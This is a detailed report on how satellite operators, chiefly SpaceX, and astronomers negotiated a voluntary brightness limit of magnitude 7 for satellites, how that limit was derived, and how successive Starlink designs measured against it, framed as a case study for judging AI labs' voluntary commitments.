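# Voluntary deals between satellite operators and astronomers, and what they show about AI labs' commitments

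## Why satellites trouble astronomers, and who could have set rules

On 23 May 2019 the US rocket company SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites of Starlink, which provides internet access from space. Starlink is a satellite constellation, a fleet of satellites, often thousands, that one operator runs as a single system. Most constellations fly in low Earth orbit, below about 2,000 km. SpaceX had suggested that people would barely see the satellites, if at all. But within days skywatchers across the world saw them crossing the sky in formation, as Liu recounted in *AAS Issues Position Statement on Satellite Constellations* (2019). On 25 May a telescope at Lowell Observatory in Arizona was photographing a group of galaxies and caught the trails of more than 25 of the satellites in one image. The International Astronomical Union's *Satellite Constellations* page reproduces the image but cautions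 that satellites fly bunched together in the days after launch and fade as they climb to their final height.

Astronomers had known for years that the fleet was coming, but they had not foreseen how bright it would be. Judging by the objects already in orbit, Patrick Seitzer of the University of Michigan had assumed the satellites would be magnitude 8 or 9, but they were magnitude 4 to 5 in their final orbits, as Wall reported in *Why SpaceX's Starlink satellites caught astronomers off guard* (2020). Magnitude is the astronomers' brightness scale, on which a higher number is fainter and a difference of 5 magnitudes is a factor of 100. Each magnitude is therefore a factor of about 2.51, and the first Starlinks, at about 4 magnitudes brighter than Seitzer had assumed, were some 40 times brighter. A satellite of magnitude 5 is about 6.3 times brighter than one of magnitude 7, the limit that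 astronomers later asked operators to respect.

The naked eye reaches about magnitude 6 under a dark sky. For *The Low Earth Orbit Satellite Population*, McDowell (2020) asked experienced hobby observers to watch nearly all of the first batch after it reached 550 km, and most of their brightness estimates fell within half a magnitude of 5.5. SpaceX vice president Patricia Cooper told astronomers in January 2020 that "the level of brightness and visibility was a surprise to us," according to SpaceNews (2020), and the company had needed months to work out the cause.

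Its founder, Elon Musk, had at first dismissed the problem. Four days after the launch, he wrote that 4,900 satellites were already in orbit and that Starlink would have "∼0% impact on advancements in astronomy". McDowell calls the comparison misleading, because a satellite is normally visible to the naked eye only if it is both large and low, and fewer than 400 objects met both conditions before the launch. But on the same day, Musk said that the Starlink team had instructions to look at making the satellites less reflective, as Drake noted in *Will Elon Musk's Starlink satellites harm astronomy?* (2019).

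The number of satellites has grown about eightfold since May 2019, when *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026) puts it at about 2,000. On 28 November 2026, the tracking site azmth listed 16,931 active satellites in *How Many Satellites Are in Orbit?* (2026), including 11,186 Starlinks. The next largest fleet, OneWeb, had 651, and Amazon's had 427. Other counts differ somewhat because they use different dates and definitions of a working satellite. *Space Statistics* (McDowell, 2026) gave 16,810 in mid-September, and the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) gave about 15,800 at the start of November. Operators plan many more satellites, though how many they will launch is unknown. Hainaut cites a list of about 1.77 million planned satellites, a million of them data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit.

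### Twilight, and what a trail does to an image

Astronomers see these satellites by reflected sunlight, when the ground is dark but the satellite is still in the Sun. For low orbits, this happens mainly in the hours after sunset and before sunrise. A satellite directly overhead at 550 km stays sunlit until the Sun is about 23 degrees below the observer's horizon, so it is still lit when full astronomical night begins at 18 degrees. As the Sun sinks further, the Earth's shadow covers more and more of the sky. McDowell calculated that at the latitudes of the major observatories, Starlink satellites would be dark for six hours in the middle of a winter night. In London in summer, some would be sunlit all night.

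A satellite at 1,200 km looks fainter than a lower one because it is farther away, but it stays visible for much longer. When it is overhead, it remains sunlit until the Sun is about 33 degrees below the horizon, compared with 23 degrees for the lower orbit. Astronomers need twilight to search for asteroids that approach the Earth from the Sun's direction. *Call to Protect the Dark and Quiet Sky from Harmful Interference* (2024) reports that population models suggest undiscovered hazardous asteroids are more numerous there. The paper comes from the International Astronomical Union's Centre for the Protection of the Dark and Quiet Sky (IAU CPS), where astronomers and operators meet.

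Satellites threaten the work of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile more than that of any other telescope. It photographs the whole visible sky repeatedly for ten years, using an 8.4-metre mirror and a 3,200-megapixel camera. Each image covers an area of more than 40 full Moons. The observatory's scientists and SpaceX engineers studied the problem together in *Mitigation of LEO Satellite Brightness and Trail Effects* (Tyson, Ivezić and colleagues, 2020). They simulated fleets of 12,000 and 48,000 satellites and found at least one trail in 40% to 90% of twilight exposures. At midnight the share was 10% to 20% in the Chilean summer and zero in winter.

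Astronomers mask out the pixels that a satellite trail crosses, which loses only about 1% of pixels in twilight images, even with 48,000 satellites. The camera's electronics cause worse damage. A bright satellite fills the pixels along its path with charge. When the camera reads them out, some of the signal leaks between neighbouring channels and creates ghost trails parallel to the real one. Hainaut adds that the ghosts also appear on other sensors in the same block of nine, so one satellite spoils far more of the image than it crosses. *A Report to ESO Council on the Impact of Satellite Constellations* (2021) puts the loss from a satellite brighter than about magnitude 7 at a whole quadrant of the camera.

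For fainter satellites, software can subtract the ghosts, but the trail itself remains, at about 100 times the noise, and can introduce small systematic errors. Because Rubin's samples are so large, such errors limit its measurements more than a shortage of data does. Tyson and colleagues explain that noise running in lines across an image can be mistaken for a signal of dark matter or dark energy. Software that detects only part of a very faint streak may also record an object that does not exist. The *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy* (2025) raises this risk for Rubin's alerts about changes in the sky.

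Tyson and colleagues simulated having the telescope wait for satellites to pass. Whenever a satellite was about to cross, the telescope paused for 10 seconds, and after three failed attempts it moved to another target. Over 30 days it made 22,662 observations without dodging, 18,255 when dodging 12,000 satellites, and 5,956 when dodging 48,000, about a quarter of the number without dodging. Astronomers using a telescope like Rubin therefore could not solve the problem from the ground and needed the operators to change the satellites.

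Most instruments are less exposed, because they see a much smaller patch of sky. In the first week Bruce Macintosh of Stanford, quoted by Drake, called the satellites "more of a nuisance than a disaster" for astronomers. But he thought that changing the sky for every human deserved discussion. Radio telescopes have a separate problem, because satellites transmit radio signals on purpose and their electronics leak radio noise.

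### The parties and what they could offer

SpaceX wanted to launch quickly and planned to have 1,584 Starlinks in orbit by the end of 2020. It presented the service as a public good, and Cooper spoke of 3.6 billion people without internet access, according to Science News' *New fleets of private satellites are clogging the night sky* (2020). SpaceX also controlled nearly everything that could reduce the harm, including the satellites' design, the way they face in orbit, and precise data on where they would be. OneWeb and Amazon were in the same position with smaller fleets.

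The American Astronomical Society (AAS), the professional body of US astronomers, had no power over the satellites. But the outcry after the launch was loud enough that SpaceX contacted the society itself, as Krafton recounts in *AAS Works to Mitigate Impact of Satellite Constellations on Ground-Based Observing* (2019). The two sides held their first conference call on 6 June 2019 and had held eight by the end of November. The AAS wanted to keep the sky usable for telescopes, and said that it did not wish to stand in the way of worldwide internet service. In return, it could offer expertise that SpaceX lacked, including measurements of the satellites, simulations and a target brightness for engineers. It could also offer a degree of public approval, which was useful to a company under criticism. The AAS kept its calls free of confidentiality agreements, while the Rubin scientists worked with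 SpaceX under one, according to a timeline published by the National Academies.

Some astronomers thought this naive. At a press conference in January 2020, the astrophysicist Ethan Siegel asked why they should trust a company that kept launching unmodified satellites, and why they did not seek regulation instead. Jeffrey Hall, who led the AAS group, agreed that regulation was necessary but said it would take "a great deal of time", and the launches were already under way. Wall quotes him as saying there was therefore "no advantage or upside to distrusting" the company. Hall's argument is fair given astronomers' weak position, and it explains why they negotiated, but it gives no reason to expect that SpaceX would deliver.

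The International Astronomical Union (IAU), with more than 13,500 members in over 100 countries, asked for both cooperation and regulation. In its statement of 3 June 2019, the IAU (2019) called on everyone in this "largely unregulated frontier" to work together, and urged the responsible agencies to devise a regulatory framework "as soon as practical". Its particular advantage was its reach beyond the United States, including access to the United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space.

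Two US federal agencies were also involved. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for several major observatories, including Rubin, and wanted to protect that investment. It could sign agreements on behalf of telescopes, and had been discussing radio interference with SpaceX and OneWeb before the first Starlink launch. The talks were sometimes difficult, and Harvey Liszt of the National Radio Astronomy Observatory complained to Drake that the companies "keep changing the parameters of their satellites without telling us". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could refuse a licence, which the NSF could not. But the FCC's remit was communications, and it had an interest in seeing broadband networks built.

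### The legal gap

Radio waves and visible light are the same physical phenomenon, but the law treats them very differently. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, divides the radio spectrum among its users, and its Radio Regulations have treaty status. They recognise radio astronomy as one of those users and give it binding protection in certain bands. According to the limits IAU CPS cites, a radio telescope may lose up to 2% of its data to interference from any one constellation and up to 5% to interference from all of them together. The protection covers only a small part of the spectrum that radio astronomers use, and no procedure divides the 5% among operators, but radio astronomers can cite a rule and complain to an authority.

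The IAU's *Understanding the Impact of Satellite Constellations on Astronomy* (2020) noted that optical astronomy had "no internationally agreed rules or guidelines" on how bright an object in orbit may be. Governments had seen no need for any, because light pollution had come from lamps on the ground, which local or national rules could deal with. The Outer Space Treaty, the foundation of space law, allows both astronomy and satellite constellations as uses of space and gives neither priority.

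The treaty does require each state to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. In the United States much of this falls to the FCC, because satellites use radio spectrum and operators need a licence to transmit. A communications agency therefore became the main gatekeeper for satellites, even though their most visible side effect was reflected light. By May 2019 it had approved nearly 12,000 Starlink satellites. Drake found that no regulatory mechanism could stop the plan as long as the aviation authority kept licensing the rockets.

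Congress could have legislated, governments could have negotiated a limit through the United Nations, and the FCC could have tried to attach a brightness condition to its licences. None of them had done so when the first batch of satellites went up. The FCC later required operators to reach agreements with the NSF, before it stepped back in 2026.

### Promises to try and promises to deliver

Voluntary commitments filled the gap. These are promises that no law obliges a firm to make, even if a regulator later refers to them. In January 2023, for example, the NSF announced an agreement with SpaceX on its second generation of satellites. The FCC had made such an agreement a condition of the licence, but SpaceNews still described it as voluntary because, apart from that condition, no law or policy required SpaceX to protect astronomy.

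The same agreement contains two kinds of promise. SpaceX said it would continue to work towards satellites no brighter than magnitude 7, which is a duty of effort, a promise to try. It also agreed not to transmit while its satellites pass over major radio observatories, which is a duty of result, a promise to reach a stated outcome. An observatory with a receiver can check the second promise. The first is much harder to break or check, because a satellite brighter than the target does not prove that the engineers stopped trying, and the company holds most of the evidence about what they tried. A firm that does not yet know whether it can hit a target has an honest reason to promise only effort, but a firm that would rather not be held to the target can make the same promise, and outsiders cannot tell which kind of firm they are dealing with.

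Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, have also made promises, before any law required them to, to limit the harm their products may do. They too know far more about their products than outsiders do. The satellite case is useful for studying which kinds of voluntary promises companies keep, before asking how much of the answer applies to AI, because it has run since 2019 and anyone with a suitable telescope can measure a satellite's brightness.

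## Setting a brightness limit both sides could use

Astronomers had asked SpaceX for fainter satellites since the first launch, but engineers need a figure to design to. That figure became a formal recommendation at SATCON1, an online workshop that the AAS and NOIRLab, the NSF's centre for ground-based optical astronomy, ran from 29 June to 2 July 2020. More than 250 people attended, and Cosmic Log's *how astronomers aim to cope with satellites glare* (2020) lists Amazon, OneWeb and SpaceX among the participants. But *Impact of Satellite Constellations on Optical Astronomy and Recommendations Toward Mitigations* (Walker, Hall and colleagues, 2020) says that the engineers came mainly from SpaceX and that the proposals rest on work by astronomers and SpaceX, "and no other stakeholders". The paper still addresses the proposals to the whole industry, and it leaves policy and regulation to a second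 workshop.

Four working groups had drafted papers in the month before. One group simulated two fleets, one of about 33,000 satellites at or below 600 km and one of about 48,000 at 1,200 km, and observatories described how such fleets would affect their work. Some graded the harm, and their grades ranged from negligible to significant but tolerable to extreme. Asteroid hunters expected significant harm, although the Catalina Sky Survey estimated that it would lose only a few tenths of a percent of its detections even if every image contained a satellite trail. Astronomers who record the spectra of thousands of objects at once, in exposures that can last half an hour, feared that a passing satellite would spoil some of the spectra without anyone noticing until later.

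The participants could not derive a brightness limit from answers like these, so they turned to the Rubin Observatory, which had studied the problem most thoroughly. It had measured in the laboratory how bright a trail its camera could tolerate.

### Where the 7 comes from

Tyson and colleagues, two of them SpaceX engineers, had begun those measurements in early summer 2019. They wanted to know when software could remove the ghost trails, which arise as signal leaks between a sensor's 16 channels. They projected an artificial trail about four pixels wide onto one of Rubin's sensors and took several thousand exposures, at levels from 100 to 250,000 electrons per pixel, a measure of how much light the sensor caught. The share of the signal that leaked changed with the trail's brightness, by 10% or more, which made the leak harder to subtract than a fixed share would have been. In some channels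 the leak was negative.

The team could correct the ghosts to below the noise only if the trail stayed under roughly 5,000 to 10,000 electrons per pixel. They simulated how bright a satellite at 550 km would have to be to produce such a trail. The first Starlinks, at about magnitude 4.5, would have produced about 40,000 electrons per pixel. A trail of 10,000 electrons per pixel corresponds to a satellite of about magnitude 5.9 in green light, and a trail of 5,000 to about 6.6. Tyson and colleagues recommended magnitude 7, which leaves some margin for imprecise measurement and for satellites in different parts of the sky.

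The limit protects astronomers' ability to repair images, which become hard to repair at brightnesses far below those that saturate the detector. Accounts of the limit sometimes give saturation, the point at which a pixel can hold no more charge, as the reason for it. But saturation occurs at about 100,000 electrons, which a satellite at 550 km would reach only at about magnitude 3.

The second reason for the number is that it also protects the view without a telescope. Walker and colleagues found that the harm jumps at two similar brightness levels, one where people can see a satellite with the naked eye and one where a camera's software can no longer correct for it. *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU* (Mallama and Cole, 2025) puts the naked-eye threshold, which it calls the "aesthetic reference", at magnitude 6 and the "research limit"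 at 7. A satellite faint enough for Rubin is therefore also invisible to nearly everyone, so astronomers could ask operators for one number on behalf of both observatories and the public.

Basing the limit on Rubin also assumes that a satellite faint enough for Rubin will be faint enough for most other telescopes. IAU CPS makes this assumption in *Consolidated CPS Recommendations*, its table of advice to operators, because Rubin combines a large mirror with a very wide view. The assumption is reasonable for cameras but weaker for the long exposures of spectrographs, where even a faint satellite can contaminate a fainter target.

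### The formula, and why higher satellites must look fainter

Other meetings then took up the SATCON1 figure. NOIRLab recounts that the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, the Spanish government and the IAU sponsored a workshop called Dark and Quiet Skies for Science and Society in October 2020. A second Dark and Quiet Skies conference and SATCON2 followed in 2021. More of the industry now took part. SATCON2's policy group included people from SpaceX, Amazon, OneWeb Airbus, the Canadian operator Telesat and the Satellite Industry Association, as well as Patricia Cooper, who had spoken for SpaceX in early 2020 and now appeared as an industry adviser. According to IAU CPS's *Consolidated Recommendations for Satellite Operators* (2023), more than 150 experts contributed to the four meetings, whose reports confirmed an acceptable brightness level.

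The IAU CPS opened in April 2022 and endorsed the limit. Boley and colleagues published its reasoning in 2025 in a research note, *IAU CPS Satellite Optical Brightness Recommendation: Rationale*. The limit now reads:

V > max[7.0, 7.0 + 2.5 log₁₀(A / 550 km)]

V is the satellite's apparent magnitude, its brightness as seen from the ground, measured through a standard filter for yellow-green light. A is the altitude of its orbit in kilometres. "Max" means the larger of the two values in the brackets, which is the fainter one on the magnitude scale. The IAU CPS allows a tolerance of 0.25 magnitudes.

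At 1,000 km, A/550 is 1.82 and its logarithm is 0.26. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 0.65, so the satellite must be fainter than magnitude 7.65. The same steps give 7.85 at 1,200 km. At 340 km the logarithm is negative, so the first value in the brackets applies and the limit is 7.0. The last column of the table shows how bright a satellite that is exactly magnitude 7.0 at 550 km would look at other altitudes if it passed directly overhead and reflected the same amount of light.

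| Altitude | Limit | The same satellite overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 340 km | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 550 km | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 km | 7.65 | 8.3 |
| 1,200 km | 7.85 | 8.7 |

The harm a satellite does to an image depends on how much light collects in each pixel. A higher satellite looks dimmer, but it also crosses the sky more slowly, so its light stays on each pixel longer. At twice the altitude it stays about twice as long, so the formula halves the permitted brightness, which makes the limit 0.75 magnitudes fainter. A higher satellite is also closer to being in focus, because Rubin focuses at infinity. A satellite at 550 km appears as a blurred ring that spreads its light over many pixels, while one at 1,200 km makes a narrower, more concentrated trail. Walker and colleagues report that a full simulation of these effects gives a limit of magnitude 8 at 1,200 km, slightly stricter than the formula.

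SATCON1's version of the formula had no fixed value for low orbits, so it would have allowed magnitude 6.5 at 340 km, which a keen observer can see under a very dark sky. Rayworth, Vida and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits*, attribute the fixed value of 7.0 to detector saturation. But detectors saturate at about magnitude 3, so the naked-eye threshold is the more convincing reason.

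As the table shows, a satellite that only just meets the fixed limit at 550 km would meet it easily at 1,200 km and miss it by a whole magnitude at 340 km. Yet Rubin's astronomers want lower orbits. *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy*, from a workshop in August 2025, concluded that moving Starlink's second-generation satellites from 550 to 350 km would cut the number of bright ones entering the camera's view by about 40%, while making their trails only about 5% brighter. *Satellite Streak Brightness Variation with Orbit Height* (2025) likewise finds that for a large satellite the effects on the trail's brightness nearly cancel between those heights. An operator that lowers its fleet can therefore help Rubin while moving further from compliance. The stricter treatment of low orbits does make sense for people looking up without a telescope, because a lower satellite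 is brighter to them, so below 550 km a single limit cannot serve both groups equally well.

### Why the limit applies to each satellite

Besides brightness, astronomers could have tried to limit the number of constellations. Participants in SATCON1 listed six ways to reduce the harm. The first, launching fewer constellations or none, was the only one they thought could eliminate it. Connie Walker of NOIRLab, who co-chaired the workshop, told reporters that "no combination of mitigations will eliminate the impact", according to AIP's FYI.

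A cap on the number of satellites would have addressed the cause of the problem, but it went against what operators were trying to do. The IAU CPS asks them to use as few satellites as their missions need, and admits that this is in "direct conflict" with their need for more satellites at low altitude to keep connections fast. Astronomers also had no figure to propose. The IAU CPS table still lists the number of trails per exposure at which harm begins as something for astronomers to define. Even with an agreed total, someone would have had to divide it among SpaceX, its rivals and countries that had not yet launched anything.

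A limit on the total brightness of the sky had a precedent in the IAU's 1979 threshold for large observatory sites, which was 10% above the natural level. But the IAU CPS reported in 2024 that satellites and debris together may already have brightened the sky by about 10%, which would leave no allowance for operators to divide. Part of that light comes from old fragments that no current operator can darken. Radio astronomers already face the same difficulty, because nobody has divided their 5% limit among operators.

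Walker and colleagues also asked operators to stay below 600 km, where satellites spend more of the night in the Earth's shadow. The case for this limit has grown stronger, because debris above about 700 km can stay in orbit for decades or centuries. But a binding limit would have affected the companies very unequally. SpaceX flew at 550 km, while OneWeb had designed its network for 1,200 km and would have had to redesign it. Lower orbits also tend to require more satellites for the same service, so astronomers could not press hard for both lower orbits and fewer satellites. The IAU CPS recommends orbits below about 600 km only "if practicable".

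Because the limit applied to each satellite, operators did not have to divide a total among themselves. Each could meet it regardless of what its rivals did, and still launch as many satellites as it liked. Engineers could also check a design against the limit before launch. Tyson and colleagues calculated that a satellite of magnitude 7 at a distance of 1,000 km reflects 44 watts per steradian, a measure of the light sent in a given direction. A design team can add up the expected reflections from each antenna and panel and compare the total with that figure. After launch, outsiders can measure the satellite's brightness from the ground. SpaceX had a further reason to accept the limit, because its first darkening experiments had made progress and Tyson and colleagues judged it on track to comply. Meeting the limit would take engineering work but would not change operators' business plans,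 which is probably the main reason they could accept it.

The limit was not easy to meet. The IAU CPS wrote in 2024 that no method had yet dimmed a satellite to the recommended level. Not every operator had helped to set the limit, either. *COMPASSE comment on U.S. export control policy regarding satellite signature reduction*, from an AAS committee, describes magnitude 7 as an "agreed-upon" limit between academia and industry, but SpaceX made up the industry side of the technical work in 2020. The number spread afterwards because it was simple. Lawrence (2025), in *Standards approach to satellite interference*, reports that France has written it into its space law and that the draft EU Space Act also contains it.

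Lawrence, an astronomer at Edinburgh, also argues that a limit per satellite is not enough. Every satellite leaves a trail, however faint, so he wants limits for a whole mission. These would cover the number of trails per patch of sky per unit of time and the probability of glints, at more than one wavelength. An operator might then fly a few bright satellites if most of its fleet were faint. Participants in the 2025 Rubin workshop similarly asked for measures of whole constellations in addition to the limit per satellite. They noted that a few large satellites may do about as much harm as many small ones.

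These critics are right about the harm, but their alternative was not available in 2020 and is still unfinished. The Rubin workshop only recommended that a group of experts develop the measures, most likely through the IAU CPS. Its organisers had invited SpaceX, Amazon, AST SpaceMobile and Eutelsat, which owns OneWeb, but only one person from these companies came, a SpaceX engineer. Astronomers were right to use the measure they had rather than wait for a better one while thousands of satellites went up, provided that nobody mistook it for a full account of the damage.

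### What the limit does not cover

The formula applies to visible light. A satellite that absorbs sunlight instead of reflecting it warms up and emits the energy as infrared radiation, so an operator can meet the limit while increasing interference with infrared telescopes. Eggl, Peel and colleagues, in *Mitigating Satellite Constellation Impacts on Astronomy*, give separate limits for six colours, from near-ultraviolet to just beyond red. They set no limit for thermal infrared and only advise operators against reducing visible brightness in ways that increase emission at 3–4 and 8–14 micrometres, the bands in which ground-based telescopes observe.

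Walker and colleagues wrote the limit for reflected sunlight that varies slowly along the orbit, and asked only for the operators' "best effort" on sudden flares. A very short flash can look like a new star. The participants in the Rubin workshop calculated that a half-second glint of magnitude 16 would average out to magnitude 20.5 over a 30-second exposure, which Rubin would easily detect. They did not yet have enough observations to say how common such glints are. Operators had asked for a clear limit on variation, and the IAU CPS now defines a large flare as one that at least doubles a satellite's brightness, but it has not said how many are acceptable.

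The formula also gives no rule for ordinary variation in brightness during a pass or from night to night. Slingshot Aerospace (2025), a company that tracks satellites, found that 82% of those in low orbit exceeded the limit at some point during one week in October 2025, but only 28% exceeded it on average.

Satellites are brightest before they reach the orbit the limit was meant for. After launch, early Starlinks spent four to eight weeks at about 380 km or climbing from there, with their solar panels laid flat to reduce drag. Tyson and colleagues cite reports of magnitude 1 to 2 in this phase, which is 100 to 250 times brighter than magnitude 7. SpaceX expected to have 200 to 300 satellites in this phase at any time while it built up the fleet. The phase is short for each satellite, but a large constellation always needs replacements. The IAU CPS calculates that 42,000 satellites that each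 last five years would mean 8,400 going up and 8,400 coming down every year. It asks operators to keep the climb and the descent short and to reduce reflections during both, but it doesn't set a magnitude for either.

The limit's largest omission is the number of satellites. The American Astronomical Society (2026) raised this with the FCC in a March filing against SpaceX's plan for a million orbital data centres. It wrote that "a modest number of objects" at magnitude 7 would probably do no lasting damage to the work of telescopes, but it warned against assuming that tens or hundreds of thousands of satellites would have no effect if they were fainter than that.

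The society had every reason to stress this reservation because it was arguing against a licence, but the reservation dates from the beginning. Tyson and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their conclusion held only for fewer than about 48,000 satellites at 500 to 600 km, and only if every operator darkened its fleet. Walker and colleagues warned that with 100,000 or more, no combination of measures could fully avoid the damage. Most people wouldn't call either figure modest, so the society's wording in 2026 was stricter than the original. Both caveats stayed in the text of the reports, but the formula that operators and legislators took from them has no term for the number of satellites, so a fleet of any size can comply with it.

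## Making the satellites fainter

SpaceX was aiming for magnitude 7 before SATCON1 recommended it. Boucher's *SpaceX Publishes Update on Starlink Satellite Brightness Issue* (2020) reproduces in full the April 2020 statement in which the company explained its plans. Most of the satellites' light came from parts that SpaceX had made white to keep them cool: the flat antennas on the underside, the dish antennas on the sides and the back of the solar panel. A white surface scatters sunlight in every direction (diffuse reflection), so people on the ground can see it for as long as the satellite is in sunlight. A mirror-like surface reflects nearly all the light in one direction, so most observers see nothing and a few see a glint that lasts a second or less.

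SpaceX's *Satellite Reflection Mitigations* (2023) equates magnitude 7 with the diffuse light from a white object of just 0.08 square metres. *Assessment of Brightness Mitigation Practices for Starlink Satellites* (Mallama, Hornig and colleagues, 2023) puts the surface area of the first Starlinks at about 26 square metres. Anthony Mallama and Richard Cole, who work with the IAU CPS, have produced many of the published brightness figures. They combine estimates by experienced visual observers with data from a robotic observatory in Russia.

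### Dark paint and visors

In early 2020 SpaceX launched DarkSat, a test satellite with a dark coating on its antennas to absorb sunlight. For *First observations and magnitude measurement of Starlink's Darksat*, Tregloan-Reed, Otarola and colleagues (2020) photographed it and an ordinary Starlink satellite on the same night in March. After correcting for distance and viewing angle, they found DarkSat 0.77 magnitudes fainter, or about half as bright. Its magnitude was 6.1 at a distance of 550 km, still brighter than the target. Williams, Hainaut and colleagues (2021) noted in *Analysing the impact of satellite constellations* that the coating also worked less well at longer wavelengths.

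The light that DarkSat's coating absorbed turned into heat, and SpaceX never used the coating on the rest of the fleet. In 2020 the company gave overheating and infrared emission as its reasons. SpaceX's later *Second Generation Starlink Satellites* says only that the paint was "less effective than desired". Both explanations are plausible, but the 2020 one is more useful to other engineers because it identifies problems that darkening causes.

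SpaceX then fitted each satellite with a visor that unfolded after launch and shaded the white antennas from sunlight while letting radio waves through. From August 2020 it launched whole batches of these VisorSats. Mallama (2021) found in *The Brightness of VisorSat-Design Starlink Satellites* that they were 1.29 magnitudes fainter than the original design, or 31% as bright.

VisorSats were sometimes much brighter than this average. The 2023 review by Mallama and colleagues reports that they flared by more than half a magnitude every 129 seconds on average, compared with every 622 seconds for the original satellites. *A Sky Brightness Model for the Starlink 'Visorsat' Spacecraft* (Cole 2021) reports magnitudes as bright as 4.0 in the part of the sky opposite the Sun, where observers could see the bright side of the solar panel. VisorSats have also become brighter with age. Mallama (2026),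 in *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites*, followed 34 of them and found that they brightened by about 0.6 magnitudes in five years, reversing nearly half of the dimming from the visor. The cause remains unknown, even after an inquiry to SpaceX.

SpaceX had abandoned visors long before anyone noticed that trend. It wanted its satellites to pass data to one another by laser so that Starlink could reach more remote regions, but the visors blocked the beams. They also added drag, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX shares how it's making Starlink satellites less bright*, a summary of a company paper. The next model, V1.5, had lasers and no visor. Its mean magnitude was 5.67, compared with 6.43 for VisorSat and 5.05 for the original, so SpaceX gave up more than half of the dimming VisorSat had achieved for a feature its service needed.

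### Mirror film, black paint and tilted panels

SpaceX covered the underside of V1.5 with a mirror film, without which the satellite would have been about as bright as the original. The film has many thin layers of plastic that bend light by different amounts. The reflections from the layers reinforce one another, so the film reflects visible light but lets radio waves pass.

A flat mirror on the Earth-facing side of a satellite makes it fainter by reflecting sunlight past the Earth and into space. In twilight, the Sun shines on the satellite's underside from slightly below, at a shallow angle. The mirror reflects the light at the same shallow angle on the other side, so the light passes over the Earth's edge. This works for as long as the satellite is in sunlight, because the Sun must then be above the Earth's edge as seen from the satellite. Just before the satellite enters the Earth's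 shadow, the reflected light comes close to the ground. In SpaceX slides comparing the mirror with a visor, the mirror is much dimmer for most of the pass but brighter at that point.

A real film has defects and a slightly rough surface, which scatter some light towards the ground. SpaceX reported in other slides, for the Rubin project, that the second version of its film scattered one-fiftieth as much light as the first. A whole satellite improves by much less because it has other surfaces. A mirror also reflects light from the sunlit part of the Earth. The 2023 review cites modelling in which this light brightens satellites low in the sky on the Sun's side, where astronomers search for hazardous asteroids in twilight. Large flat surfaces also produce glints. Rayworth and colleagues found Starlinks unusually concentrated at the angles where flat surfaces reflect like mirrors, and argue that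 darker materials can do little about the glints.

SpaceX uses black paint on parts that the film does not suit, such as dishes and angled surfaces. It developed its own paint, which has a fifth of the mirror-like reflection of the darkest paint previously available for use in space. Because black parts run hotter, SpaceX also had to qualify components for higher temperatures and add material to absorb the heat. It also changed the white backing between the solar cells to dark red, which made the panels hotter and less efficient. SpaceX says that black materials are still brighter than mirrors, so the paint is its second choice. It introduced both the paint and the improved film on its second-generation satellites, so observers cannot separate their effects on brightness.

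The solar panels needed a different solution, because they have to face the Sun to produce power. While satellites climb to their final orbit, SpaceX rolls them so that their edge points at the Sun and little light falls on the flat surfaces. SpaceX introduced the roll after the original model, and observers found that it made the satellites 10 times fainter at the same distance. The roll also reduces power and time in contact with the ground, and it can point one of the satellite's navigation cameras straight at the Sun.

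SpaceX introduced a similar manoeuvre for satellites in their final orbit with the V2 Mini, which it began launching in 2023. When a Mini approaches the line between day and night, it turns its panels edge-on to the Earth's horizon, so people on the ground see only the panels' dark side. SpaceX told the Rubin project that this reduces power generation and network efficiency "significantly", and it made the panels larger to compensate. At equal distance, Minis in their final orbit were 2.79 magnitudes (a factor of 13) fainter than Minis in the early weeks after launch, before SpaceX applied the measures. This is the largest effect anyone has measured for a Starlink design, though it also reflects other changes in the satellites' orientation.

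The first observations put the mean magnitude of these Minis at 7.06, which would have met the limit. After many more observations, the mean was 6.36. The observers had since concentrated on the angles at which Minis are brightest, which may explain part of the difference.

### Brightness by generation

The table gives mean magnitudes from *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU* for satellites in their final orbits. The apparent magnitudes are averages over satellites at different heights in the sky. The next column adjusts every measurement to a distance of 1,000 km so that the designs can be compared. The limit for every design is an apparent magnitude of 7.0. DarkSat is missing because its observers used a different scale.

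| Model | Altitude | Mean apparent magnitude | At 1,000 km | Year published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1.0, the original | 550 km | 5.05 | 5.89 | 2021 |
| VisorSat | 550 km | 6.43 | 7.21 | 2021 |
| V1.5, first mirror film | 550 km | 5.67 | 6.34 | 2025 |
| V2 Mini | 550 km | 6.36 | 7.22 | 2023, extended 2025 |
| V2 Mini | 485 km | 6.24 | 7.15 | 2025 |
| V2 Mini | 450 km | 5.97 | 7.15 | 2025 |
| V2 Mini Direct-to-Cell | 350 km | 5.16 | 6.47 | 2025 |

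No model has met the limit on average, and the Mini is no fainter than SpaceX's second design, the VisorSat of 2020. But a Mini has 116 square metres of surface, more than four times as much as the earlier models. Per square metre, it reflects about one-fifteenth as much light towards observers as the original did. SpaceX used this improvement to fly bigger satellites at the same brightness.

### Lower orbits

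SpaceX also lists lower orbits among its measures for astronomy. It twice asked the FCC to change its first-generation licence so that satellites could fly lower, and it says the AAS endorsed this. *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (Mallama, Karpov and Cole, 2026) reports that by 2026 its satellites were operating at 350 to 475 km.

For a telescope like Rubin, moving a satellite from 550 to 350 km hardly changes the brightness of its trail, because the effects of distance, speed and focus nearly cancel. Directly overhead, the satellite looks about 2.5 times (one magnitude) brighter at the lower altitude. But it crosses the sky at about 1.3 degrees per second instead of 0.8, so its light falls on each pixel for about 63% as long, and the poorer focus spreads that light over a trail about 1.6 times as wide.

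A lower satellite also enters the Earth's shadow sooner. Rayworth and colleagues calculated that, on an October night with 11.2 hours of darkness, satellites would be visible from their site in Ontario for 2.6 hours at an altitude of 350 km, 4.2 hours at 550 km, and 9.8 hours at 1,200 km. Lower orbits are therefore clearly better for Rubin.

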